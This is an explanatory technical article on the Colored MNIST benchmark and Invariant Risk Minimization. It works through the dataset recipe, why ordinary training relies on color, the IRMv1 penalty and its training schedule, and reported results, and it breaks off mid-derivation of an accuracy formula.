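# Colored MNIST as a demonstration of invariance-based learning

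## What is Colored MNIST, and what was it built to test?

Colored MNIST is a synthetic image-classification task in which a model receives a handwritten digit, drawn in red or green, and predicts whether it is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues built it for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test the training method of the same name (IRM), which is meant to keep a model from relying on features that don't predict the answer reliably in other settings. During training, color predicts the answer better than the digit's shape does. In the test, the link between color and answer reverses, so a model that learned to rely on color gets most of the images wrong.

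The digits come from MNIST, a standard dataset of 28×28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The usual task, sorting the images into ten classes, is easy. *The Fisher-Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (2022) reports 98.5 percent test accuracy for a plain network with two hidden layers, and 98.1 percent with label noise at a rate of 0.3. So if a network does badly on Colored MNIST, the cause is probably something other than an inability to read digits or a few wrong labels.

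### Cows, camels and environments

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the worry behind the task with a network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network reaches a low error on these pictures but fails on a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to label green scenes as cows and beige ones as camels.

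Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), does nothing to prevent this. It pools all the training examples and looks for the model with the lowest average error. ("Risk" is the expected error, and "empirical" means it is estimated from the available examples.) By that criterion, the background is as good a feature as the animal if using it lowers the average. The usual justification for ERM assumes that test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the cow on the beach breaks that assumption.

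The proposal in *Invariant Risk Minimization* starts with storing data in separate environments. An environment is a dataset collected or generated under one set of conditions, such as at one location or with one measuring set-up. Suppose that 80 percent of the cows in photographs from one country stand in pastures, and 90 percent do in photographs from another. Green is strongly associated with cows in both countries, but not equally, while what makes an animal a cow is the same in both. The background is then a spurious feature, which here means an input feature whose link to the label changes between environments.

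Pooling the two collections removes this clue, because the pool has only a single figure of 85 percent (if the two are the same size). The makers of MNIST similarly shuffled older NIST scans, which came from different writers under different conditions, so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that shuffling makes the training and test data more alike but discards information about what stays stable across writers.

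### The claim under test

Colored MNIST tests whether a learner can identify a spurious feature without being told which one it is. The learner is given two training environments and told which one each example comes from. Color, the spurious feature, correlates with the label in the same direction in both environments, but more strongly in one. The learner is supposed to use that difference to discard color, and then perform well in a third environment that differs from both.

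In symbols, write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a model $f$ in environment $e$. ERM makes the average of $R^e(f)$ over the training environments small. What Arjovsky and colleagues want to make small is

$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e} R^e(f),$$

where the maximum runs over all the environments that could arise, including ones nobody has collected data from. (OOD stands for "out of distribution".)

Colored MNIST tests a case that the theory in *Invariant Risk Minimization* does not cover. The paper proves that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments when the data and the model are linear, and the theorem requires a number of training environments that grows with the size of the problem. Arjovsky et al. looked for a similar guarantee for nonlinear models such as neural networks and did not find one, but they hoped that two environments would be enough in many problems.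 The paper's other experiment uses artificial linear data, so Colored MNIST is the only one that tests whether a network can learn a stable feature from raw pixels with two environments and no theoretical guarantee.

### The recipe

The construction takes four steps for each MNIST image:

1. Give the image a preliminary label $\tilde{y}$: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip $\tilde{y}$ with probability 0.25. The result is the final label $y$, which the model has to predict. These random flips are the label noise.
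3. Flip $y$ with probability $p$ to get a color bit $z$. This $p$ is the color-flip probability, the chance that an image's color disagrees with its final label. It is 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Color the digit red if $z = 1$ and green if $z = 0$.

A 7, for example, is a high digit, so its preliminary label is 1. This label is flipped to 0 with probability 0.25, so some legible 7s are labeled "low". If the label stays 1 and the 7 belongs to the training environment with $p = 0.2$, its color bit also stays 1 with probability 0.8, which makes it red; otherwise it is green. In the test environment, a 7 with the same label would be green with probability 0.9.

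Multiplying the two coins gives the share of all 7s that end up with each combination of label and color.

| Environment | Label 1, red | Label 1, green | Label 0, red | Label 0, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, p = 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| Training, p = 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Test, p = 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.025 |

The two label-1 columns add up to 0.75 in every row, so a 7 has the same chance of being labeled 1 in every environment, even though its color depends on the environment. For a 2, the table is the same with the labels and colors swapped.

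Papers differ on which color goes with which label. In *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024), for example, label 0 is mostly red in training. The choice doesn't matter, because the two colors are interchangeable.

### What the network receives

"Red" and "green" refer to which of two input channels contains the digit. The released code first shrinks each image to 14×14 pixels by keeping every second row and column, which reduces the computation needed for training. It then stacks two copies of the shrunken image, one for each color channel, and sets one copy to zero. A red 7 is a grid containing the 7 followed by a grid of zeros, and a green 7 has the same grids in reverse order. The network receives both grids as a single row of 392 numbers, so the color determines which half of the input is all zeros. This is much easier to detect than the difference between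 a 4 and a 9.

Later papers give different numbers of images. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) gives 25,000 for each training environment and 10,000 for the test environment, whereas *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) gives 30,000 and 10,000 and describes its environments as exactly those of the original. The original code uses 25,000. It shuffles the first 50,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images and assigns them alternately to the two training environments. It uses the remaining 10,000 training images as the test environment and does not use MNIST's own test set.

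The figure of 30,000 comes from splitting all 60,000 training images in two and using MNIST's test set for the third environment, as *FL Games* (2022) does. The difference is unlikely to affect results much, but two papers can both report on "the original" Colored MNIST and have used different images. Other variants differ more from the original. The version in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the benchmark suite DomainBed, has 70,000 images at full 28×28 resolution, and *Environment-Robust Representation Learning with Empirical Bayes* (2026) uses six training environments and a different mechanism for the colors.

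### Why the recipe has this shape

Step 3 bases the color on the final label $y$, not the preliminary label $\tilde{y}$, and the task depends on this choice. If the color followed $\tilde{y}$, it would be an unreliable copy of information already in the shape, and it would add nothing once the network had recognized the digit. Because the color follows $y$, it carries information about the random label flip in step 2, which the shape does not. In the table, among green 7s in the training environment with $p = 0.1$, label 0 is three times as common as label 1 (0.225 against 0.075). A model with the lowest possible error there has to classify a green 7 as low (label 0), even if it recognizes the digit. In the environment with $p = 0.2$, the best guess for a green 7 is also "low", by a smaller margin. In the test environment, 27 out of 28 green 7s have label 1.

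The order of dependence is therefore digit, then label, then color. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) draws it as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variable depends on which. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same order in a small numerical example that compares several existing training methods. A number $X_1$ plus noise gives $Y$, and $Y$ plus more noise gives $X_2$. The variance of the noise is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best coefficient for predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ is exactly 1 in both. $X_2$ also predicts $Y$ very well, but its best coefficient is about 0.95 in one environment and 0.98 in the other. In Colored MNIST, the digit corresponds to $X_1$ and the color to $X_2$.

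The digit's relationship to the label has to be the same in every environment so that the learner has a stable feature to rely on. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives this relationship as a probability table in which the label is 1 with probability 0.75 for the digits 5 to 9 and 0.25 for the digits 0 to 4, in all three environments. With label noise of 0.25, the digit agrees with the label 75 percent of the time. Color agrees with it 80 and 90 percent of the time in the two training environments, so the unreliable feature is the better predictor during training. Because the test labels contain the same noise, 75 percent is also the highest accuracy any model can expect from shape alone.

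The code assigns images to environments at random, so the mix of digits and the share of each label are practically identical across environments, and only the color rule changes. Arjovsky and colleagues concede that, as a result, another family of methods could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. These methods train the network so that, for each label, its outputs have the same distribution in every environment. They would fail if, for example, one environment contained more 3s than another, but Colored MNIST has no such differences. Success on the task is therefore evidence that a method can discard color, but weaker evidence that IRM in particular is needed.

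Setting $p = 0.9$ in the test environment makes reliance on color easy to detect. A color-only model scores 10 percent, and any score clearly below 50 percent is a sign that the model uses color. At $p = 0.5$, color would have been pure noise, and a color-only model would have scored 50 percent, the same as a model that had learned nothing. The value 0.9 also lies far outside the range of the training environments. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, methods that guard against the worst training environment, or the worst mixture of them, can be expected to work between the training values, here for $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2. IRM is supposed to extrapolate beyond that range, and a test at $p = 0.15$ could not have distinguished it from those methods.

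A learner has little evidence to extrapolate from. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* describes the task with three adjustable numbers: the label noise (0.25), the average color-flip probability over the two training environments (0.15) and the gap between them (0.1). ERM trains on the pooled data, so it responds to the average. A learner can tell that color is unreliable only from the gap, which amounts to roughly 5,000 mismatched colors among the 25,000 images in one training environment and 2,500 among the 25,000 in the other.

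## Why does ordinary training rely on color?

ERM minimizes average error on the pooled training data, and on Colored MNIST a model can't reach that minimum without using color.

### What each feature can score

A color rule that predicts "high" for red and "low" for green, whatever the digit, is right with probability $1-p$. A shape rule that predicts from the digit alone is limited by label noise to 75 percent accuracy in every environment.

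| Rule | Training, p = 0.1 | Training, p = 0.2 | Both training environments | Test, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the training data, color predicts the label ten percentage points more accurately than shape does. A network could use both, though, and it isn't obvious from the table how well the best combination would do at test.

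### The two-bit model

In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) replaced each image with two bits. The label $Y$ is $+1$ (high) or $-1$ (low), each with probability one half. The first bit, $X_1$, stands for the digit's class and equals $Y$ with probability 0.75. The second bit, $X_2$, stands for the color and equals $Y$ with probability $1-p$. Whether $X_1$ matches $Y$ is independent of whether $X_2$ does.

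The model draws the label first and then the digit class, whereas the actual dataset is made by assigning labels to existing digits. The order makes no difference to the resulting data, because the label flip is symmetric and low and high digits are about equally common. The model can also reduce each image to two bits, digit class and color, because once these are known, the details of the handwriting give no further information about the label.

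A predictor in this model is four numbers, one output for each combination of digit class and color. Kamath and colleagues use the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\hat{y}-y)^2$, where $\hat{y}$ is the output and $y$ the true label. The best output for a combination is then the average label of its training examples, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. Its sign gives the predicted label, and its size indicates confidence.

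In the pooled training data, the color-flip probability averages 0.15. Take a red 7, so that digit and color both point to "high". The label is $+1$ if neither bit was flipped and $-1$ if both were, so the average label is

$$\frac{0.75\cdot 0.85 \;-\; 0.25\cdot 0.15}{0.75\cdot 0.85 \;+\; 0.25\cdot 0.15} \;=\; \frac{0.6375-0.0375}{0.675} \;\approx\; 0.89.$$

For a green 7, the digit points to "high" and the color to "low". One of them has to be wrong, and the average label is

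$$\frac{0.75\cdot 0.15 \;-\; 0.25\cdot 0.85}{0.75\cdot 0.15 \;+\; 0.25\cdot 0.85} \;=\; \frac{0.1125-0.2125}{0.325} \;\approx\; -0.31.$$

Low digits give the same numbers with the signs reversed, which completes the predictor:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| High digit | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Low digit | 0.31 | −0.89 |

Every output in the red column is positive and every output in the green column is negative, so the best pooled predictor makes the same decisions as the color rule. Its expected accuracy on the training data is therefore 85 percent, the highest that any combination of color and shape can achieve.

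The digit still affects the prediction, but only its confidence. Using the digit along with color lowers the training loss to 0.218, from 0.255 for the best predictor that uses color alone. The best predictor that uses shape alone outputs $\pm 0.5$ and has a loss of 0.375.

The same result holds under the logistic loss, which is more common for classification. The best output is then the logarithm of the odds that the label is "high", which is the sum of a contribution from the digit and one from the color. The digit contributes $\pm\ln(0.75/0.25)\approx\pm1.10$ and the color contributes $\pm\ln(0.85/0.15)\approx\pm1.73$, so the prediction follows the color when the two conflict. In general, the best pooled predictor follows color whenever the average color-flip probability is lower than the label noise, and here it is 0.15 against 0.25.

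### The same predictor at test

In the test environment, digit and color point to different labels in 70 percent of the images, compared with 32.5 percent in training. The predictor follows the color and is nearly always wrong on these images. It is also wrong on three quarters of the images where digit and color agree, because with $p = 0.9$ the label noise has flipped the labels of most such images. Overall, it gets 90 percent of the test images wrong.

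The predictor that is optimal in training has a squared loss of 0.985 at test. Kamath and colleagues compare this with 0.375 for the shape rule, which has the same loss in every environment, and with 0.5, about half as much, for a predictor that always outputs zero. Much of the loss comes from confident mistakes on images where digit and color agree but the label differs. These images make up only 22.5 percent of the test environment but contribute about 0.40 of the 0.985.

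### Reading the measured scores

Arjovsky and colleagues report that their network, trained with ERM, reached 87.4 percent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 percent in the test environment. The network clearly relies mostly on color, but both scores are higher than the 85 and 10 percent that the two-bit model predicts.

The network's training accuracy is 2.4 points above the 85 percent ceiling, which means it gets about 1,200 more of the 50,000 training images right than the best possible rule does. With that many images, luck in the random flips would move the ceiling by a few tenths of a point at most. The network can only exceed it by this much by memorizing peculiarities of individual images whose labels no general rule based on color or shape could have predicted correctly.

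Networks often memorize exceptions when a spurious feature works for most of the data. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes networks that predict atypical training examples correctly because a small portion of their neurons has memorized them. It also reports that accuracy stays poor on new examples of the same atypical kind.

The test score shows that the network doesn't use color alone, since a pure color rule would score 10 percent. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) tested this more directly by evaluating an ERM network on color-reversed images, with and without the digits. The network scored 23.9 percent with the digits and 9.4 percent with only the color, which is about what a color rule would score. So the shape of the digit changes some of the network's decisions, although it changes none in the two-bit model.

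Memorization may also explain this. In the training data, color disagrees with the label in 15 percent of the images, and the digit agrees with the label in three quarters of those. A network that fits some of these exceptions mostly learns to follow the digit on them, and part of that could carry over to similar test images. Accuracy would rise from 10 to 17 percent if the network followed the digit on only about one in nine of the test images where digit and color conflict, and followed color on the rest. This is a guess that fits the numbers, and other departures from the ideal predictor could have the same effect.

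### Pooling, more data and reweighting

Pooling the two training environments hides the difference between them, as in the cow example. The pooled data looks exactly like data from a single environment with $p = 0.15$, where color would be a good feature.

More data doesn't solve the problem either. With unlimited examples, ERM would arrive at the outputs 0.89 and 0.31, so a larger sample only brings the network closer to them. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, tested this on the original task with ten runs for each training set size. ERM's test error was 78.0 percent with 1,000 training images, 74.7 percent with 10,000 and 72.0 percent with 60,000. Random guessing would give 50 percent. With the same 60,000 images, IRM's error was 32.8 percent, so the larger sample contains useful information about color that ERM doesn't use.

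The small decline in ERM's error is consistent with the two-bit model, but the model doesn't explain it. The ideal pooled predictor has an error of 90 percent, so a network that approached it would get worse with more data. Ahuja and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data, which gave their network many chances to memorize exceptions and may partly explain why it did better than the ideal predictor. They also prove that, for a family of linear and polynomial models in which some features are effects of the label, as color is here, ERM keeps relying on those features even with infinite data.

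A more promising idea is to keep the environments separate and give more weight to the one where the model does worse. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that minimizing the worst error among the training environments amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the errors. ERM is the special case with equal weights. The approach can therefore work only if some choice of weights makes a model prefer shape.

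On Colored MNIST, no weighting of the two training environments stops ordinary training from relying on color, because the best guess for a green 7 is "low" in both. Ahuja and colleagues put the probability of "high" for such an image at 0.25 with $p = 0.1$ and about 0.43 with $p = 0.2$, where $p$ is the probability that the color disagrees with the label. Every weighted mixture of the two environments gives a probability between these values, so it stays below one half.

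Reweighting does move the predictor's outputs closer to zero. With all the weight on the environment with $p = 0.2$, where color is less reliable, the best output for a green 7 moves from $-0.31$ to about $-0.14$. In the two-bit model, this lowers the squared loss at test from 0.985 to about 0.83, which is still worse than always predicting zero. Accuracy stays at 10 percent.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) compared networks trained on a Colored MNIST task with empirical risk minimization (ERM) and with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which focuses on the group of examples with the highest loss. When the link between color and label changed, the worst-case error was about 0.95 for ERM and 0.90 for group DRO. Reweighting could change the decisions only if color were a weaker signal than shape in at least one training environment, which requires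 a color-flip probability above 0.25 there.

### Why the label noise is essential

Colored MNIST deliberately mislabels a quarter of the images to limit how well shape predicts the label. Without this noise, the digit would determine the label completely. A network that read the digits correctly would then make no errors in any environment, and color could not improve its predictions. In the two-bit model with zero label noise, the best pooled output for a green 7 is $+1$, the same as for a red 7, however strongly color correlates with the label.

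The best pooled predictor follows color only if the label noise exceeds the average color-flip probability of 0.15. The noise must also exceed 0.2 for color to be the stronger signal in both environments, which makes reweighting ineffective. The original value of 0.25 satisfies both conditions. The size of the noise relative to the color-flip probability matters more than its exact value. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023), which sets the label noise at 0.2, finds that ERM generalizes better as the color-flip probability in training rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

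Ahuja and colleagues also built a variant without label noise. They gave each digit a random color, then kept or discarded the image with a probability that depended on whether the color matched the digit's class. In the remaining images, color agreed with the label 90 and 80 percent of the time in the training environments and 10 percent of the time at test, as in the original task, but the label was always the digit's true class. ERM's test error fell from 47.3 percent with 1,000 training images to 15.8 percent with 10,000 and 8.2 percent with 60,000. So a strong correlation between color and label that reverses at test isn't enough to make ERM fail when it has plenty of data.

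With 1,000 images, though, the network did hardly better than guessing, and label noise can't be the reason. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest a second mechanism in the dialogue that closes their paper. Spurious features are often simpler to detect than real ones, and when a network has few examples relative to its size, training tends to find the simplest solution that fits them. Color is much simpler than the shape of a digit. In the original task, both this preference for simple features and the statistical advantage of color lead the network to rely on color.

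The same dialogue argues that ERM has a good chance of success when some model can reach zero error in every environment, although ERM might need data from many environments. However, *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) observes that both ERM and IRM can still fail on classification tasks in which the stable features contain all the information about the label, as the digit does in the noise-free variant.

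## How can a penalty across two environments reveal that color is unreliable?

The best guess for a green 7 is "low" in both training environments, but the guess is more likely to be right in one than in the other. IRM uses that difference. It tries to describe the images so that any given description has the same label probabilities in every training environment.

### What stays the same

In the two-bit model, the probability that the label is "high" depends on what the model knows about the image:

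| Known about the image | Training, p = 0.1 | Training, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| High digit | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| High digit, red | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| High digit, green | 0.25 | 0.43 |

Only the row for the digit alone has the same value in both columns. Adding color improves the predictions in each environment but makes them differ between environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues call a representation (any function that turns an image into a description) invariant if the same classifier, applied to its output, is optimal in every environment. Under the squared and logistic losses, the optimal classifier depends only on the average label of the images that share a description. So a representation is invariant if images with the same description have the same average label in every environment.

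In the two-bit model, a representation can only sort the four combinations of digit class and color into groups. There are 15 ways to do that, few enough to check them all. Kamath and colleagues computed the average label for every possible group and found that only three of the sortings are invariant. One puts all the images in a single group, one sorts them by digit class, and one sorts them by whether digit and color agree. The last is useless because the label is "high" half the time in both groups. Sorting by digit class is therefore the only invariant option that helps with prediction.

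IRM turns this into an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments, $\Phi$ is the representation, and $w$ is the classifier that turns the output of $\Phi$ into a prediction. The composition $w\circ\Phi$ applies $\Phi$ and then $w$, and $R^e$ is the risk in environment $e$, as before. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ on top of $\Phi$ has lower risk than $w$ in any training environment. Without the constraint, the formula is ERM.

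### From the constraint to a penalty

The constraint is hard to enforce in a neural network, because checking a candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier for it in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that takes little computation.

Gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, would be pushed the wrong way by an obvious candidate for the penalty, the distance between $w$ and the best classifier for each environment. Suppose $\Phi$ outputs the stable feature along with the spurious one multiplied by a small number $c$. The best classifier undoes the shrinking by giving the spurious feature a weight that grows as $c$ falls. The distance therefore grows as the representation comes closer to dropping the spurious feature, and it falls to zero only when $c$ is exactly zero.

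The penalty they settled on avoids this problem, and the resulting method is called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} \Big[\,R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\,\Big].$$

$\Phi$ is now the entire network, which outputs one number per image, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies this output. Because $w$ is fixed at 1, it doesn't affect the predictions. The symbol $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}$ is the derivative with respect to $w$ at that value, which measures how fast the loss in environment $e$ would change if all the outputs were scaled up slightly. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the squared derivatives count relative to the ordinary loss.

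If the derivative is negative, the model is underconfident in that environment and would do better with larger outputs. If it is positive, the model is overconfident. The penalty is zero only if the outputs have the right scale in every training environment.

### The penalty by hand

Under the squared loss $\tfrac12(\hat y-y)^2$, the derivative is the average of $(\Phi(x)-y)\,\Phi(x)$ over the images $x$ in the environment. Take a color rule that outputs $+c$ for red and $-c$ for green. Its squared output is always $c^2$. The color matches the label with probability $1-p$, so output times label averages $(1-2p)\,c$. The derivative is therefore

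$$c^2-0.8\,c\ \text{ for } p=0.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad c^2-0.6\,c\ \text{ for } p=0.2.$$

For the color rule, the derivative is zero at $c=0.8$ in the first environment and at $c=0.6$ in the second. No nonzero $c$ makes it zero in both, because the right confidence in color depends on the environment. For a shape rule that outputs $+c$ for high digits and $-c$ for low ones, the derivative is $c^2-0.5\,c$ in both environments, so $c=0.5$ makes it zero in both.

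Kamath and colleagues prove that, for any fixed rule in the two-bit model, the derivative is a straight-line function of $p$. A straight line that is zero at two points is zero everywhere, so a rule with zero penalty at $p=0.1$ and $p=0.2$ also has the right scale in the test environment, where $p=0.9$.

How large does $\lambda$ have to be? The table adds up the losses and penalties of three rules over the two training environments.

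| Rule | Summed loss | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Color, c = 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.0098 |
| Shape, c = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Always output 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The value $c=0.7$ is the best compromise for the color rule on the pooled data. Its derivatives in the two environments are $-0.07$ and $+0.07$, whose squares sum to 0.0098. The color rule's loss is 0.24 lower than the shape rule's, so the shape rule has the lower penalized loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds $0.24/0.0098$, or about 24.

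This comparison covers only two rules, but the full minimization can also choose rules that mix color and shape. The next table gives the best mixed rule for several values of $\lambda$, assuming that the rule treats low and high digits symmetrically.

| λ | Output for a high digit in red | Output for a high digit in green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
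| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 91,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model's decisions switch from color to shape at a $\lambda$ of about 40, where its output for a green 7 changes sign. Color still affects the model's confidence well beyond that point, and only a very large $\lambda$ removes the effect. The penalty works here because the label noise is 0.25. With much less label noise, some rules that use color also have zero penalty.

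The network on the real images uses the logistic loss. For a rule that always outputs $+c$ or $-c$ and is right with probability $q$, the derivative is then

$$c\,\big(\sigma(c)-q\big),\qquad \sigma(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-c}},$$

where $\sigma(c)$ is the probability that the model assigns to its own prediction. The derivative is zero if the stated confidence equals the actual accuracy. A color rule would have to be 90 percent confident in one environment and 80 percent in the other, but it has only one $c$. A shape rule can be 75 percent confident in both. The comparison of the two pure rules gives a similar threshold here, with $\lambda$ at about 19.

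### The training run

The network has no convolutional layers. Kamath and colleagues describe it as having one hidden layer, but the released code builds two, each with 390 units. With 392 inputs and one output, the network has about 306,000 adjustable weights for 50,000 training images.

Each training step uses all 25,000 images from each of the two training environments, which makes the penalty simpler to compute. If the derivative were estimated from a small random batch, its square would be too large on average, because the noise gets squared too. For small batches, Arjovsky and colleagues therefore suggest multiplying the derivatives from two independent batches. The Colored MNIST code just squares the derivative for the whole environment.

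| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Units per hidden layer | 390 |
| Learning rate (Adam optimizer) | 0.00049 |
| Weight on the squared size of the network's weights | 0.0011 |
| Training steps | 501 |
| Step at which the penalty weight jumps | 190 |
| Penalty weight after the jump | 91,257 |

The odd-looking values come from a random search. For the first 190 steps, the penalty weight is 1, not 0. In the two-bit example, a weight of 1 adds only 0.0098 to the color rule's loss of 0.51, so the network at first learns much as it would under ERM and learns to use color.

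At step 190, the penalty weight jumps to 91,257 and stays there for the remaining 311 steps. From then on, the code also divides the entire loss by 91,257 to keep the gradients in a reasonable range. The division doesn't change which model scores best. The penalty now dominates the objective, with a weight of 1 compared with about 0.00001 for the classification loss. Before the division, the color rule from the two-bit example would reduce the classification loss by 0.24 but add a penalty of almost 900.

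### Collapse to a constant output

A network that outputs zero for every image also has zero penalty, because scaling zero changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues point this out and argue that the ordinary loss rules out such a model. In the two-bit model, the ordinary loss does prevent it from having the best possible score, since its summed loss is 1.00 and the shape rule's is 0.75.

Training can still get stuck there, though. Suppose the network starts at zero and moves toward the shape rule as $c$ gradually increases from 0 to 0.5. The summed penalty is $2(c^2-0.5c)^2$, which is zero at both ends but reaches 0.0078 halfway. Multiplied by 91,257, this becomes a barrier of roughly 700, while crossing it lowers the loss by only 0.25. Gradient descent won't cross that barrier in small steps. Arjovsky and colleagues warn more generally that the objective is nonconvex (it can have several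 separate low points), so the result depends on where training starts.

This is probably why the schedule matters so much. A newly initialized network has outputs close to zero, so a heavy penalty from the start would tend to keep them there. After 190 steps of nearly ordinary training, the outputs are far from zero, and in the two-bit model the penalty only falls along a path from ERM's predictor to the shape rule. The table's rows for different values of $\lambda$ lie on that path. A real network can change in many more ways, so it may not follow this path.

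Sampling noise can also lead IRMv1 to the constant predictor. Kamath and colleagues took three training environments with color-flip probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then shifted the label noise and color-flip probabilities by at most half a percentage point to imitate a finite sample. The shape rule no longer had exactly zero penalty. For small $\lambda$, IRMv1 gave nearly the same results as it did without the shifts, but beyond a certain value its solution jumped to the constant. Shifts of this size are realistic, because with 25,000 images per environment, chance typically moves the measured label noise by about 0.3 percentage points. The original task is somewhat less sensitive to this noise because it has only two training environments, and a rule can cancel a small mismatch between two environments by relying slightly on color.

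Nakano's *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* provides evidence that this happens in practice. It describes an independent attempt to reproduce the Colored MNIST result without knowledge of the original code. After many hyperparameter settings and various tricks, the reproduction reached more than 70 percent accuracy in training and more than 60 percent at test, close to the published figures. However, training was quite unstable and depended on the random seed, which fixes random choices such as the network's initial weights.

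The most common failure was the collapse just described, which happened when the penalty was too strong relative to the loss. The network converged to the same output for every image, accuracy stuck at 50 percent in all the environments, and training never recovered. When the penalty was too weak, the network behaved as it does under ERM, with more than 80 percent accuracy in training and about 10 percent at test. Starting with a penalty weight of zero and raising it slowly with each pass through the data helped most. Nakano later found the original code, in which the penalty weight jumps suddenly, and concluded that it matters most to begin with what is effectively ERM and add the penalty afterwards.

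Even then, Nakano chose to stop training once accuracy was acceptable in every environment, including the test environment. Nakano acknowledges that this is not good practice but could not find a principled stopping rule that used only the training environments. For real datasets, Nakano suggests holding out a separate environment for validation, which raises the minimum from three environments to four.

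## What did the original experiment report, and what does the grayscale model show?

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM, with IRM, and with ERM on grayscale versions of the images. They trained each model ten times. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation of the accuracy, in percent, over the ten runs.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
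| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Grayscale model | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Random guessing (hypothetical) | 50 | 50 |
| Optimal invariant model (hypothetical) | 75 | 75 |

The last two rows are calculations. A coin toss is right half the time, and a model that recognizes every digit and ignores color is right whenever label noise has not flipped the label. The training column averages accuracy over the two training environments, on the same images the network trained on, so memorization can raise it above what a general rule could reach, as it did for ERM.

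IRM's accuracy is 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training but 49.8 points higher at test. Its test accuracy is well above 50 percent, so the network must be using the shape of the digits for most of its decisions. The test score may be somewhat inflated, though. *Fishr* (2021) reports that IRM's settings came from a random search over 50 trials, and the score would be too high if the best trial was chosen by its accuracy in the test environment.

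### The grayscale model

The grayscale model adds an image's two color grids together and feeds the sum to the network. Since one grid is all zeros, the sum is the plain digit. A red 7 and the same 7 in green become the same 196 numbers, so the network can't give them different outputs.

*When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* defines a colored image as the digit image multiplied by a color code, so removing the color recovers the original digit exactly. The grayscale model learns by ERM on the pooled data, with no penalty. This works because the only feature left has the same relationship to the label in every environment.

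Arjovsky and colleagues could build the grayscale model because they knew color was the feature to remove, having added it themselves. IRM isn't given this information, so they call the grayscale model an oracle, and it serves as a reference for IRM rather than a competitor. In the cow example, somebody might suspect that the pastures are misleading, but no simple calculation removes a pasture from a photograph.

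In the dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish IRM from building a known invariance into a network. Convolutional layers, for instance, apply the same filter everywhere in an image, which helps a network recognize an object wherever it appears. IRM is supposed to discover invariances that nobody has specified.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) uses "oracle" for a network trained on colored images in which color and label are unrelated, rather than for a grayscale model. That network could use color, but color doesn't help it predict the label. On a version of Colored MNIST where ERM scored 85 percent in training and 10 percent at test, this oracle scored 74 percent in both, within about a point of the grayscale oracle.

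A grayscale model is also useful when a method fails. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports applying the original IRM code to a different set of colored digits, with the data divided into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ERM in any of the runs, while the grayscale model worked perfectly. The shapes were therefore learnable with that code, and the problem was getting IRM to discard the color.

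### What the gaps mean

The label noise makes the scores hard to read, because it hides most of the difference between a good digit classifier and a mediocre one. Let $a$ be the probability that a model which ignores color recognizes the digit's class (low or high) correctly. If it does, its prediction matches the label with probability 0.75. If it doesn't, the prediction matches only when the noise has flipped the label, which has probability 0.25. So

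$$\text{accuracy} = 0.75\,a + 0.25\,(1-a) = 0.25 + 0.5\,a.$$

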